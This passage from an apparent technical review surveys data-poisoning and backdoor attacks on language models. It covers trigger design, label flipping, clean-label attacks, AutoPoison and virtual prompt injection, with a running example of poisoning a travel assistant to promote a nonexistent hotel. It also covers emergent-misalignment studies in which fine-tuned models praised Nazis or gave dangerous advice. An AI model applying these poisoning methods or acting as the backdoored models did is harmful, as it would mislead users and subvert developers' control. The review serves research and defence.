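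A model trained on poisoned sentences that contained both trigger words often reacted to either word alone, because nothing in its training had shown that one was insufficient. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore added two clean counterexamples for each poisoned sentence, one with only the first word and one with only the second. For an XOR trigger, the counterexamples would have to include sentences with both words and a normal answer.

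The researchers controlled the training themselves, so this was model poisoning, but an attacker who could only supply data would have to plant the counterexamples too. These are part of the poison set, even though they contain normal answers and look harmless. Counting only the examples that showed the poison behaviour would understate by a factor of three how much data the attacker had to place.

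*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* combines two meta-triggers, the sentence structure described above and the subjunctive mood. Other attacks split the trigger into parts. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that divides it between the system message and the user's message, and another, PoisonShare, that spreads it over several turns of a conversation. For these attacks, x has to be the whole conversation. If the travel assistant's trigger were "green" in one message and "umbrella" three messages later, a filter that checked each message separately would miss it.

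*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses trigger words that only some people use. If the trigger is "truck", American users may activate the behaviour by accident, while British users who write "lorry" never activate it. The method makes several words act as one trigger by adjusting how the model represents each word internally. This requires control of the model, so an attacker who can only supply data cannot use it.

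### Several triggers in one model

Sivapiromrat and colleagues studied an attacker who can only supply data and plants several triggers at once. The attacker adds examples to an instruction-tuning set, inserting a two-word name such as "James Bond" into each text and changing the label to the wrong one. The set had ten tasks with about 500 examples each. Each trigger appeared in 150 examples spread over five tasks, a poison rate of 3% per trigger, or about 9% in total with three triggers. The researchers trained three fairly small open models (Llama 3.2-3B, Qwen 2.5-3B and Gemma 2-2B) and tested them on classification tasks not used in training.

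Learning three unrelated triggers together barely changed how often each one worked. On Llama, "James Bond" succeeded 89.5% of the time alone and 88.2% when the model had also learned "Martin King" and "Paris France". The other differences, across all three models, were also under two percentage points. "Tom Jerry", a name that was not a trigger, still produced the target label 18% to 22% of the time, so the baseline for success rates in this study should be roughly 20% rather than zero.

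The models also reacted to parts and variants of a trigger. When Llama had learned only "James Bond", "James" alone succeeded 42.7% of the time and "Bond" 40.8%, compared with 86.8% for the full name in that experiment. "Bond James" succeeded much less often than "James Bond". Substitutes such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" were weaker than the original but still had a noticeable effect.

Next, the researchers chose extra triggers according to how similar their embeddings were to those of "James Bond". An embedding is the vector with which a model represents a token. They ranked each word's 100 nearest neighbours and trained separate models with triggers from ranks 1–10 (close), 11–50 (intermediate) and 51–100 (distant). "Jim Bar" and "John Land" are examples of such triggers. They then separated "James" from "Bond" by up to 20 other tokens, which they had not done in training. These are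 the success rates on Llama:

| Tokens between "James" and "Bond" | "James Bond" only | With close triggers | With intermediate triggers | With distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 89.1% | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 87.2% | 73.4% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 45.7% |

Results were similar on the other two models. With close triggers and a gap of 20 tokens, the rate was 87.5% on Qwen and 97.2% on Gemma. The extra poisoned examples that come with training on several triggers are unlikely to explain the gain, since models trained on several distant triggers did hardly better than the model with one trigger.

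Sivapiromrat and colleagues take this as evidence that the model links the two words over a long distance, but much of the effect has a simpler explanation. In the model with close triggers, "James" alone succeeded 70.9% of the time, so a "Bond" 20 tokens later added at most about 16 percentage points. The inserted tokens also included names such as "Henry" and "Mary", and a model that had learned to react to "James", "Jim" and "John" might react to those too. The experiment shows that similar triggers make a backdoor less exact, but it is weaker evidence that the model retains the first half of a trigger until the second appears.

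The researchers also proposed a way to repair a poisoned model. They compared its weights with those of a clean model and found the largest differences in the embeddings and the early MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. They then reset chosen parts of the poisoned model to their original values and retrained those parts on the same data without the poison. On Llama, retraining all the MLP layers reduced the attack's average success rate from 90.3% to 26.8%, and retraining the embeddings as well reduced it to 23.0%. Retraining the whole model gave 22.6%, and retraining only the embeddings gave 86.6%.

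The repair that nearly matched full retraining still updated 78% of the weights, which limits what it saves. It also needs a clean copy of the training data, and a developer who has one could train again from the start. The researchers also claim that poisoning mainly changed the size of the weights and not their direction, but the cosine similarities they give as evidence are greater than 1, which is impossible.

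All of these results come from classification, where the researchers took whichever permitted label had the highest probability, so a small change in probability can be enough to change the label. In open-ended generation, a partly activated trigger might make "Hotel Quillmere" a thousand times more probable without the model ever producing it in an answer. Wallace and colleagues found that generated text was harder to influence than a classifier's labels. They fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative text after "Apple iPhone". Fewer than 50 poisoned examples had no effect, even when they contained the phrase, and 150 concealed examples made just under 20% of the continuations negative.

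Other experiments show that triggers can work well when a model generates text. Xu and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model produce chosen strings more than 92% of the time, though a fixed string is much like a label. The result from He and colleagues is more relevant because their models wrote free text in response to varied wordings of a condition. Loose triggers, and several triggers at once, would therefore plausibly work in open-ended generation too. These experiments do not support extending the finding about 20-token gaps to open-ended tasks, which Sivapiromrat and colleagues leave to future work.

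### How exact a learned trigger is

The model learns whatever separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, not T itself, and that can be broader than the attacker intended. If no clean travel question mentions an umbrella, the word "umbrella" or any closing remark about luggage may be enough to make the model mention the Hotel Quillmere.

Xu and colleagues tested near misses by cutting their trigger instructions short. Success rates were still high when only the first 10% of the instruction remained. They had compressed or encoded the instructions for this test, and much of the resulting text looked like random characters. A model that had learned to give the target label after any garbled instruction would produce the same result, so the test does not show that the models recognised the start of a particular string. PoisonBench, a benchmark for poisoned preference data, tests triggers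 that were not in the training data at all.

A loose trigger increases the risk of discovery. Suppose that one travel question in 10,000 mentions an umbrella and that half of those mentions activate the behaviour. In a million questions, the assistant would recommend a nonexistent hotel 50 times, and some of the customers would complain.

A strict trigger fails when the input is reworded. He et al. translated prompts into Chinese and back into English, then gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo. This reduced the success rate of one fixed-trigger attack from 34.8% to 2.8%, but that of their own attack only from 94.3% to 88.0%. Exact phrases may also leave evidence in the model. Reese et al. observed that, after the first token of a trigger, a poisoned language model gave the remaining tokens extremely high probability. A defender who guessed how the phrase began might be able to recover the rest.

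Attackers have some control over how strict a trigger is. Clean counterexamples make it stricter, and varied wordings or similar triggers make it looser. Their choice depends on who is supposed to activate the behaviour. Someone who plans to type the trigger personally can use a strict one. To make the assistant advertise the Quillmere to strangers, an attacker would need a looser trigger, such as any mention of rain, because hardly any customer will write the umbrella sentence word for word. But the company's own testers might well mention rain too and activate it.

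## Labels: flipped, false and correct answers

The label function L, which puts the Hotel Quillmere into the travel assistant's answers, applies only in training, because the model generates its own answers at test time. The word "label" comes from classification and must be used loosely to cover everything that language models train on.

### What counts as a label

According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, a "label" for a language model can be a class tag, such as the "positive" attached to a review, or the mark in a preference pair. In the travel example, the label is a whole written response.

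Changing a correct two-value class tag or preference pair always makes it wrong, because each has only one alternative. A written response, however, can be changed in many ways that leave it correct. If the attacker replaced the riverside guesthouse with another pleasant guesthouse in Lisbon, L would change the answer without making it false.

### Label flipping

The SpamBayes attack relied on the text of the messages, whose label "spam" could still be correct. Label flipping changes only the label. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) cites a 2011 attack on support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. The attacker chooses the training labels that, when flipped, most increase the error on separate validation data.

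Paudice and colleagues wrote this choice as an optimisation problem. The attacker may flip p labels in the training set and wants to maximise

(1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(w, (xⱼ, yⱼ)), where w = A(Sₚ).

Here Sₚ is the training set after the flips, A is the learning algorithm, w denotes the resulting weights, and ℓ is the loss on each of n validation examples. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 labels out of 100, so the attack uses a greedy search. It tries flipping each label on its own, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the most damaging flip, and repeats with the remaining labels. Twenty flips take 1,810 training runs, which is quick for a linear classifier with 100 examples but infeasible for a large language model.

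Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classifier's error by 4.5 on Spambase, a public collection of emails, by 6.0 on handwritten digits and by 2.8 on breast cancer data. These are worst-case figures, since the attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. Paudice and colleagues also tested a repair that gives an example the majority label of its nearest neighbours. With 20% of the labels flipped, the repair brought the error on the email and cancer data back to about its normal level.

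### Combining the two functions

Each function can either change its half of a training example or leave it alone, which gives four combinations.

| In training | L leaves the answer unchanged | L changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| T leaves the input unchanged | No altered examples; the attacker can only add or remove genuine ones | Label flipping |
| T changes the input | Clean-label backdoor, if the answer still fits the input | Dirty-label backdoor |

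The attack on the travel assistant is a dirty-label backdoor. Without the umbrella sentence, it would be label flipping. For a clean-label version, the attacker would promote a real hotel and add the umbrella sentence only to questions whose original answers already recommended it. Even if neither function changes anything, the attacker can copy the answers that recommend the hotel many times, or withhold the answers that recommend other hotels.

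"Label flipping" describes what L does and "trigger-based" describes what T does, so one attack can be both. "Long-range" is a looser term, but it also describes T if it means that the parts of a trigger are far apart, such as "James" and "Bond" with 20 tokens between them. Surveys often list these terms as separate classes, even though they can overlap. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* puts label flipping and trigger-based backdoors in separate groups but notes that its groups overlap. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* distinguishes the two by effect, saying that label flipping lowers performance in general and backdoors cause particular errors. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) uses "label-flipping attack" for a backdoor that changes both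 the input and the label.

### Backdoors from labels alone

The two cannot always be told apart by their effects. In the FLIP attack, which Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) describe in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, the attacker changes only the labels of training images, but the finished model reacts to a trigger that was never in its training data.

The attacker first trains a private model on images with the trigger pasted on, and saves its weights at many points along the way. The next step is to find labels for the clean images that would move the weights in nearly the same direction. Starting from saved weights θₖ, one training step on the poisoned images leads to θₖ₊₁, and one step on clean images with the new labels leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

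‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².

At this stage each label is a set of probabilities over the classes. Finally, the attacker flips the labels that lean most strongly towards a wrong class. Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of 99.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 percentage points. In this attack T leaves images unchanged in training but adds the trigger at test time.

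Jha and colleagues considered labels that come from crowd workers or another model. When an ordinary backdoored model labelled clean images for a second model to train on, the backdoor's success rate in the second model was only 0.2%, but labels designed with a variant of FLIP did transfer the backdoor. Language-model developers also fine-tune on responses written by other models, though the experiments covered only image classifiers.

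Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 flipped labels. A faint wave pattern over the whole image succeeded 99.7% of the time, close to the published figure. A small patch succeeded only 32.4% of the time in a single run, compared with 99.9% in the original paper. Their patch covered nine pixels, whereas Jha and colleagues describe a nine-pixel patch in each of the four corners, which may explain part of the gap.

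Since every image is genuine, a defender can only look for labels that do not match their images. Dey and Islam compared each label with those of the image's nearest neighbours, much as Paudice and colleagues had done. When they measured nearness with the poisoned model's representations, the check scored 0.546 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With a public image encoder that was not trained on these labels, it scored 0.967. The poisoned model had been trained on the false labels, so it placed the mislabelled images near the class they were falsely assigned to. Deleting the suspicious images and retraining removed the backdoor for one pair of classes, but about a quarter of the attack's success remained for three other pairs.

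### Correct labels in images and in text

Fendley and colleagues call an attack clean-label if a human would judge every altered example to have the right label. In images, attackers manage this by changing the pixels very slightly. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method that starts from a test image xₜ, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and a training image x_b from the class the attacker wants it assigned to. The poisoned image is the x that minimises

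‖f(x) − f(xₜ)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²,

where f gives the network's internal representation of an image and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term brings x close to the test image inside the network. The second keeps it looking like x_b to a person, so the original label still seems right.

Readers can see most changes to text, and even a small change can reverse its meaning. Fendley and colleagues give the example of inserting the word "no". If "There is reason to stay here" becomes "There is no reason to stay here", the label "positive" becomes wrong even though L did not change it. If the attacker also changes the label to "negative", the label is correct even though both functions made changes. Whether a label is clean therefore depends on whether it fits the finished example, not on whether L is the identity. To keep labels correct in text, attackers usually replace words with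 synonyms or have a model rewrite the sentence.

Correct labels also make a backdoor harder to plant. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that a standard image backdoor is ineffective if all the poisoned images have correct labels. The model can classify those images from their content, so the trigger adds little. Similarly, in a glowing film review with "cf" inserted, a word like "wonderful" already predicts the label "positive". The paper's remedy was to make the poisoned images hard to classify without the trigger. However, *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) points out that an attacker who keeps the labels correct alters only examples of the target class and need not decide beforehand which other class to attack.

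*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* reports that an attack on a sentiment classifier reached a 100% success rate with fewer than 300 falsely labelled examples, but needed close to 3,000 correctly labelled (clean-label) ones. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports a misclassification rate of 55.6% after only 100 clean-label examples. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) selected the examples to poison deliberately instead of at random. Clean-label versions of four older attacks then outperformed BITE, a leading clean-label attack, in many configurations.

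### How many more examples clean labels need

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion*, tried to use as few poisoned examples as possible, whether the labels were false or correct. They looked for trigger words that already pushed an unpoisoned BERT classifier towards the target label, such as "stunning" for positive film reviews and "WNBA" for sports news. They then selected examples by repeated trial, discarding those that the model easily assigned to the target class and replacing them with others chosen at random.

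On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, an attack using ten poisoned reviews with false labels (0.145% of the data) succeeded 90.19% of the time, while the clean-label attack used 3% of the data and succeeded 93.46% of the time. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, ten examples with false labels (0.008%) gave a success rate of 97.35%, while the clean-label attack used 1.5%. Fendley and colleagues contrast the 0.145% for false labels with the 1.5% for clean labels, but those figures come from different datasets.

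The percentages also have different denominators, because Zeng and colleagues define the clean-label rate as a share of the target class alone. If half of the roughly 6,900 film reviews are positive, 3% is about 100 reviews, ten times as many as with false labels. If a quarter of the roughly 120,000 news stories are about sport, 1.5% is about 450 stories, 45 times as many as with false labels. These ratios are rough because the success rates differ and the paper once describes the 1.5% as a share of all samples.

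Some of the success is also unrelated to poisoning. Inserting one of the chosen words raised the attack success rate on a clean model by about 28% for film reviews and 15% for news. A neutral trigger, such as the umbrella sentence, would not produce this increase.

### A clean-label attack on a single sentence

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, described an attack that uses correctly labelled training data and leaves the test input unaltered. The attacker picks one test sentence, such as a negative film review, that they want the model to classify as positive. They take the 300 positive training sentences closest to it in BERT's internal representation and replace words with synonyms to bring the sentences closer still, within limits on meaning and fluency. The poisoned sentences keep their positive label. After training on them,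 the model has many positive examples near the chosen sentence and classifies it as positive.

The researchers attacked one sentence at a time. Across 300 attempts with the smaller of two BERT models, they succeeded 98.0% of the time on film reviews, 99.0% on offensive language and 92.8% on news topics. Two of their choices favoured the attacker. They froze BERT's own weights, so the representations that the attacker had aimed at did not change, and they tuned the learning rate for a high success rate.

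Fendley and colleagues classify this attack in different places under synonym triggers, identity triggers, and attacks without an explicit trigger. Each description fits part of it. In training, T replaces words with synonyms and L is the identity. At test time, T is also the identity, and the test part of the poison set is a single sentence. The same synonyms in another sentence would not be expected to activate anything. If a backdoor requires a trigger, this attack does not create a backdoor, despite the paper's title. It fits better among what Goldblum and colleagues call training-only attacks.

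Gan and colleagues also asked three annotators to check the labels. The annotators judged 99% to 100% of the examples correctly labelled, compared with 71% to 80% for a rare-word attack. The second range is surprisingly high for an attack that gives its poisoned examples false labels, probably because the annotators saw 300 examples from the whole training set, most of them clean. Gan and colleagues cite their small number of poisoned examples as one reason for their attack's good result. Those examples made up about 0.7% of the film reviews, so a random sample of 300 would contain about two. If the annotators saw such a sample, the 100% is almost no evidence that the poisoned labels were correct.

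### Measuring disagreement with a human

Fendley and colleagues propose replacing the choice between "clean" and "dirty" with a measure called human label disagreement (HLD). They print it as

HLD = Σ I_h(L(y), x), summed over all (x, y) in P(Dₚ).

Dₚ is the training part of the poison set, and P applies T and L to each example in it. I_h returns 1 if the label matches the one a human would give, and 0 otherwise.

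As printed, the formula counts agreement instead of disagreement. It also applies L twice, because P has already applied it once. And it gives a total, not a share, so larger poison sets tend to have higher scores. A corrected version is

HLD = (1/|A|) Σ d(x′, y′), summed over all (x′, y′) in A,

where A holds the poisoned examples in their final form and d is 1 if a human judges the answer y′ wrong for the input x′, and 0 otherwise. An HLD of 0 means that every label is clean. This version also covers examples that the attacker wrote from scratch, but it has no value for a pure deletion, which leaves A empty.

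For the travel assistant, A contains 200 examples. A reviewer who looks up the Hotel Quillmere will reject all 200 answers, so HLD = 200/200 = 1. The printed formula gives 0, because applying L again changes nothing and no answer matches the human's. The table also includes two attacks on film reviews that originally had correct labels.

| 200 poisoned examples | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
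|---|---|---|
| Travel answers that recommend the Hotel Quillmere | 0 | 1 |
| Film reviews with the label flipped | 200 | 1 |
| Film reviews with a harmless trigger and the correct label | 200 | 0 |

For the flipped reviews, the second application of L restores the original label, so the printed formula cannot tell them from correctly labelled ones.

The HLD can also fall between 0 and 1. If the attacker promoted a real hotel chain, and 30 of the 200 questions concerned cities where it has no hotel, the HLD would be 30/200 = 0.15. The result also depends on how carefully reviewers check the responses. A reviewer who only checks that each response answers the question might accept every mention of the Quillmere, which would give an HLD of 0. With preference pairs, reviewers will sometimes disagree with honest annotators, so they should also rate a sample of clean pairs to measure how often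 they disagree without an attack.

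## The poison behaviour: what the trained model is made to do

The attacker on the travel assistant wants answers that recommend the Hotel Quillmere. To find out how often the attack works, someone has to decide which answers count. Fendley and colleagues use a success function F for this, which takes the reference answer y from the test data and the model's own answer y′. For classifiers, F has two standard forms, where t is the label that a targeted attacker chose:

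F(y, y′) = 1 if y′ ≠ y, otherwise 0 (untargeted)

F(y, y′) = 1 if y′ = t, otherwise 0 (targeted)

The attack success rate is the average of F over the test inputs.

Neither the untargeted nor the targeted rule suits written answers. If the reference answer to the Lisbon question recommends the guesthouse near the river, an unpoisoned assistant would almost never reproduce that answer word for word, so the untargeted rule would give a success rate of nearly 100% before any attack. The targeted rule would count only one exact answer as a success, although any answer that recommends the Quillmere would satisfy the attacker.

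### Concrete tasks and meta-tasks

Fendley and colleagues divide poison behaviours into concrete tasks and meta-tasks. A concrete task is a fixed operation on the output, such as returning a chosen label or including a chosen word. Mentioning the Hotel Quillmere is a concrete task, because a string search can detect it. A meta-task requires the output to fit a concept, such as "contains an insult". A function φ scores the output y′ against the concept from 0 to 1, and F(y, y′) = φ(y′).

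The review uses intermediate scores in one place for uncertainty about whether the attack succeeded, and in another for the strength of the behaviour. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that a remark may or may not be an insult, or that it is definitely a mild one. An average of 0.5 is even more ambiguous, because it could also mean that half the customers received a severe insult and the other half received none. Reporting the share of answers above a stated cut-off avoids some of this confusion.

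A function of the output alone also can't define every behaviour. "I can't help with that" is a malfunction when the user asks about hotels, but the right reply when the user asks for a bomb recipe. For behaviours like this, φ must also take the input, written φ(x, y′).

### Training towards a score

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) introduced the idea of a meta-task in *Spinning Language Models*. They trained models to slant their output in a chosen way whenever the input contained a trigger word, usually "Bolshevik". A summary of a news story can be flattering and still accurate, whereas a classifier that labels a negative review "positive" is wrong.

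A separate classifier judged the slant, which caused a technical problem. The classifier takes words as its input, but a language model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Picking one word at each position would prevent training from passing the classifier's error back to the language model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov skipped that step. They used the probabilities to take a weighted average of the classifier's word vectors, and fed the classifier these averages, or "pseudo-words":

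φ(σ(θ(x)) × W).

Here θ(x) denotes the language model's raw scores, σ turns them into probabilities, and W is the classifier's table of word vectors. The classifier stays fixed, and only the language model changes. Its training loss has four parts:

ℓ = α L_main(x, y) + (1 − α) L_meta(x\*, z) + (1/c) [α L_main(x\*, ỹ) + (1 − α) L_meta(x, z̄)].

In this formula, x\* is the input with the trigger, ỹ is its reference summary, z is the slant the attacker wants, and z̄ is the opposite slant. The two L_main terms keep the summaries accurate with and without the trigger. The term with z trains the model to produce the attacker's slant when the trigger is present. The term with z̄ trains it towards the opposite slant when the trigger is absent, to keep the attacker's slant out of those summaries. The constants α and c set the balance between the terms.

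Although Fendley and colleagues describe the meta-task as a regression problem, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define it as a yes-or-no test. They report the share of outputs that the classifier assigned to the chosen label. For a summarising model trained on about 204,000 BBC articles, the trigger raised the share of positive summaries to 65.3%, compared with 41.2% for the original model. Word overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 on a standard measure.

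On other data, the slant was less limited to inputs with the trigger. For patent summaries, the share of positive outputs without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, probably because of the term with z̄. A classifier's label may also differ from a reader's judgment. When the trigger was present, the classifier labelled 94.4% of a small text-generating model's continuations as positive, but one sample about a lion used the word "fantastic" three times in a few sentences.

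Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov controlled the training, so their attack was mainly model poisoning. They explained that poisoning the data directly would be hard because someone would have to write a flattering summary of every article. No program could do this automatically, since the attack was meant to create such a program. By 2023, commercial language models would write slanted text on request, which removed the obstacle for attackers who can only supply data.

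### Behaviours and their tests

The table lists the main behaviours that attackers might specify and a suitable test for each.

| Behaviour | Type of task | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on demand | Meta | Check whether another language model finds the text far less predictable than a clean model's answers |
| Refusal on demand | Meta | Check that the answer declines a harmless request and does not go on to fulfil it |
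| Loss of refusals | Meta | Check that the answer gives real help with a harmful request |
| Mention of an entity | Concrete | Search for the name, and subtract the clean model's rate |
| Slanted sentiment | Meta | Have a judge rate the answers, and compare them with a clean model's answers to the same questions |
| False belief | Concrete with fixed options, otherwise meta | Ask in several wordings and check the answers against a reliable source |
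| Disclosure of the prompt | Concrete | Compare the output with the text of the hidden instructions |
| Insecure code | Concrete for a fixed snippet, otherwise meta | Search for the snippet, or analyse the code for weaknesses |

A test can easily measure the wrong thing. Counting apologies would overstate refusals, because an answer may open with an apology and then help anyway. If the test instead counts harmful requests that were not refused, it would overstate the harm, because some of those answers may be useless.

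### AutoPoison: inserting a name

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) uses a language model to write the poisoned responses. Its method, AutoPoison, adds a request to mention a brand, such as McDonald's, to an ordinary instruction and has GPT-3.5-turbo respond. The training example then pairs this response with the original instruction. In the review's terms, T is the identity, so the poisoning changes only the response, through L.

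To make models mention McDonald's, researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of 52,000 instruction-tuning examples. They trained OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on the data and tested them on about 15,000 human-written instructions. The share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose with the poison rate, and larger models were more susceptible. Inserting "at McDonald's" at random points in existing responses had less effect. One poisoned model put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies.

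A fictional brand, "Snake Emporium", affected the model more than the three other targets compared, which included a rare restaurant name and a web address. An invented hotel may therefore be easier to promote than a famous one, perhaps because the model learned nothing about the invented one during pretraining.

Shu and colleagues found no significant loss of general ability, but their tests could hardly have detected one. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question where guessing gives 25%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% when trained on clean data and 25.36% when 10% of the data was poisoned.

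A second attack made the models refuse harmless requests, such as how to repair an air conditioner. An answer counted as a success only if it refused and gave a reason. The poisoned responses for this attack were easier to notice. GPT-4 rated a sample of them 4.36 out of 10, compared with 7.95 for responses with the brand inserted and 8.07 for clean ones.

### Virtual prompt injection: steering a topic

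Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced the "virtual prompt injection" attack in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker chooses a set of inputs X_t, such as all instructions that involve discussing Joe Biden, and an instruction p, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The poisoned model should follow p whenever the input is in X_t and answer normally otherwise.

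To make the data, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write instructions about the topic. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answered them with p attached, and the researchers then removed p. They replaced 520 of the 52,000 clean examples used to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with these pairs of instructions and answers. ChatGPT judged the sentiment of the trained model's answers to 200 new instructions per topic. The table shows how many were negative.

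| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Clean Alpaca with p in the prompt | 11% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
| Alpaca poisoned with virtual prompt injection | 44.5% | 72% | 32% |
| text-davinci-003 with p in the prompt | 44% | 76.5% | 34% |

The poisoned Alpaca came close to text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's training responses and was given the instruction openly. This makes Alpaca's 44.5% rate of negative answers more impressive than it looks, because some test instructions, such as one asking for Biden's key achievements, were hard to answer negatively. With only 26 poisoned examples, 0.05% of the data, the rate for Biden was still 26%.

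AutoPoison's lower scores are weak evidence about its quality, because the main difference between the two methods in this comparison was the poison set. AutoPoison used randomly chosen instructions, presumably few of which concerned Joe Biden, and an instruction to criticise him changes little in an answer on an unrelated topic such as cooking.

Yan and colleagues also poisoned a model to add a harmless line that prints "pwned!" to Python code. The poisoned model included the line in 39.6% of its answers to 164 programming problems, compared with 95.7% for text-davinci-003 when its prompt contained the instruction. The attack began to work at a poison rate of about 0.5%, ten times the lowest rate that shifted sentiment, so a behaviour that is easy to test for can be harder to teach than a change in sentiment. Unlike Shu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues found that a larger model was more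 resistant to this attack, though size made little difference to the negative sentiment attack.

### When behaviour spreads beyond the examples

Virtual prompt injection had little effect outside its target. The "pwned!" line appeared in only 3.0% of answers to Java questions, and sentiment on related topics hardly changed. By contrast, the political slant in Chen and colleagues' experiments spread from one topic to others. The most striking spread so far appeared in 2025, in experiments that were not intended to plant a backdoor.

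Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

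Betley and colleagues used two control datasets, one with secure code and one in which users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suggested that models generalise from what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions, and that a teacher's request gives an innocent explanation for insecure code.

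Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer in any one field, but not after training on correct answers. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

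Wang and colleagues also found the misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it was not simply the result of undoing earlier safety training. They found it again when they used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. No malicious model had written those answers, so o3-mini probably did not just copy the misalignment from the source of its training data.

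Researchers looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal representations that became more active after the harmful training. One direction was typically active on text about toxic characters. Adding it to the original model's representations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. This supports the idea that narrow training can strengthen a character the model already represents.

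Most of this evidence comes from synthetic data. When Wang and colleagues trained on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. On their tests, about 200 benign examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

The reported rates also depend heavily on scoring. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common rule in which a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the rates vary with the small set of questions, the judge and these thresholds. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight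 open models trained on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few aligned examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but the researchers then noticed that response lengths differed between the datasets. When they equalised the lengths, repeated training could push the models into misalignment and out again. This is a reason for caution about rapid cures such as the one Wang and colleagues report, though it does not explain away their controls with correct answers.

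### Backdoors that form by generalisation

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether such cures remove the misalignment or only hide it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The researchers had built the link between fish and poison into the data, but no recipe contained bad advice about boredom or money.

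They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time if a system message asked for the answer as a Python string. Without the message, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The request for a Python string acted as an unplanned trigger.

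Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python message. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), too few to show how serious the remaining risk is.

The teaching dataset, one of Betley and colleagues' original controls, was less harmless than it had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned preparing material for a class. The rate after training on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

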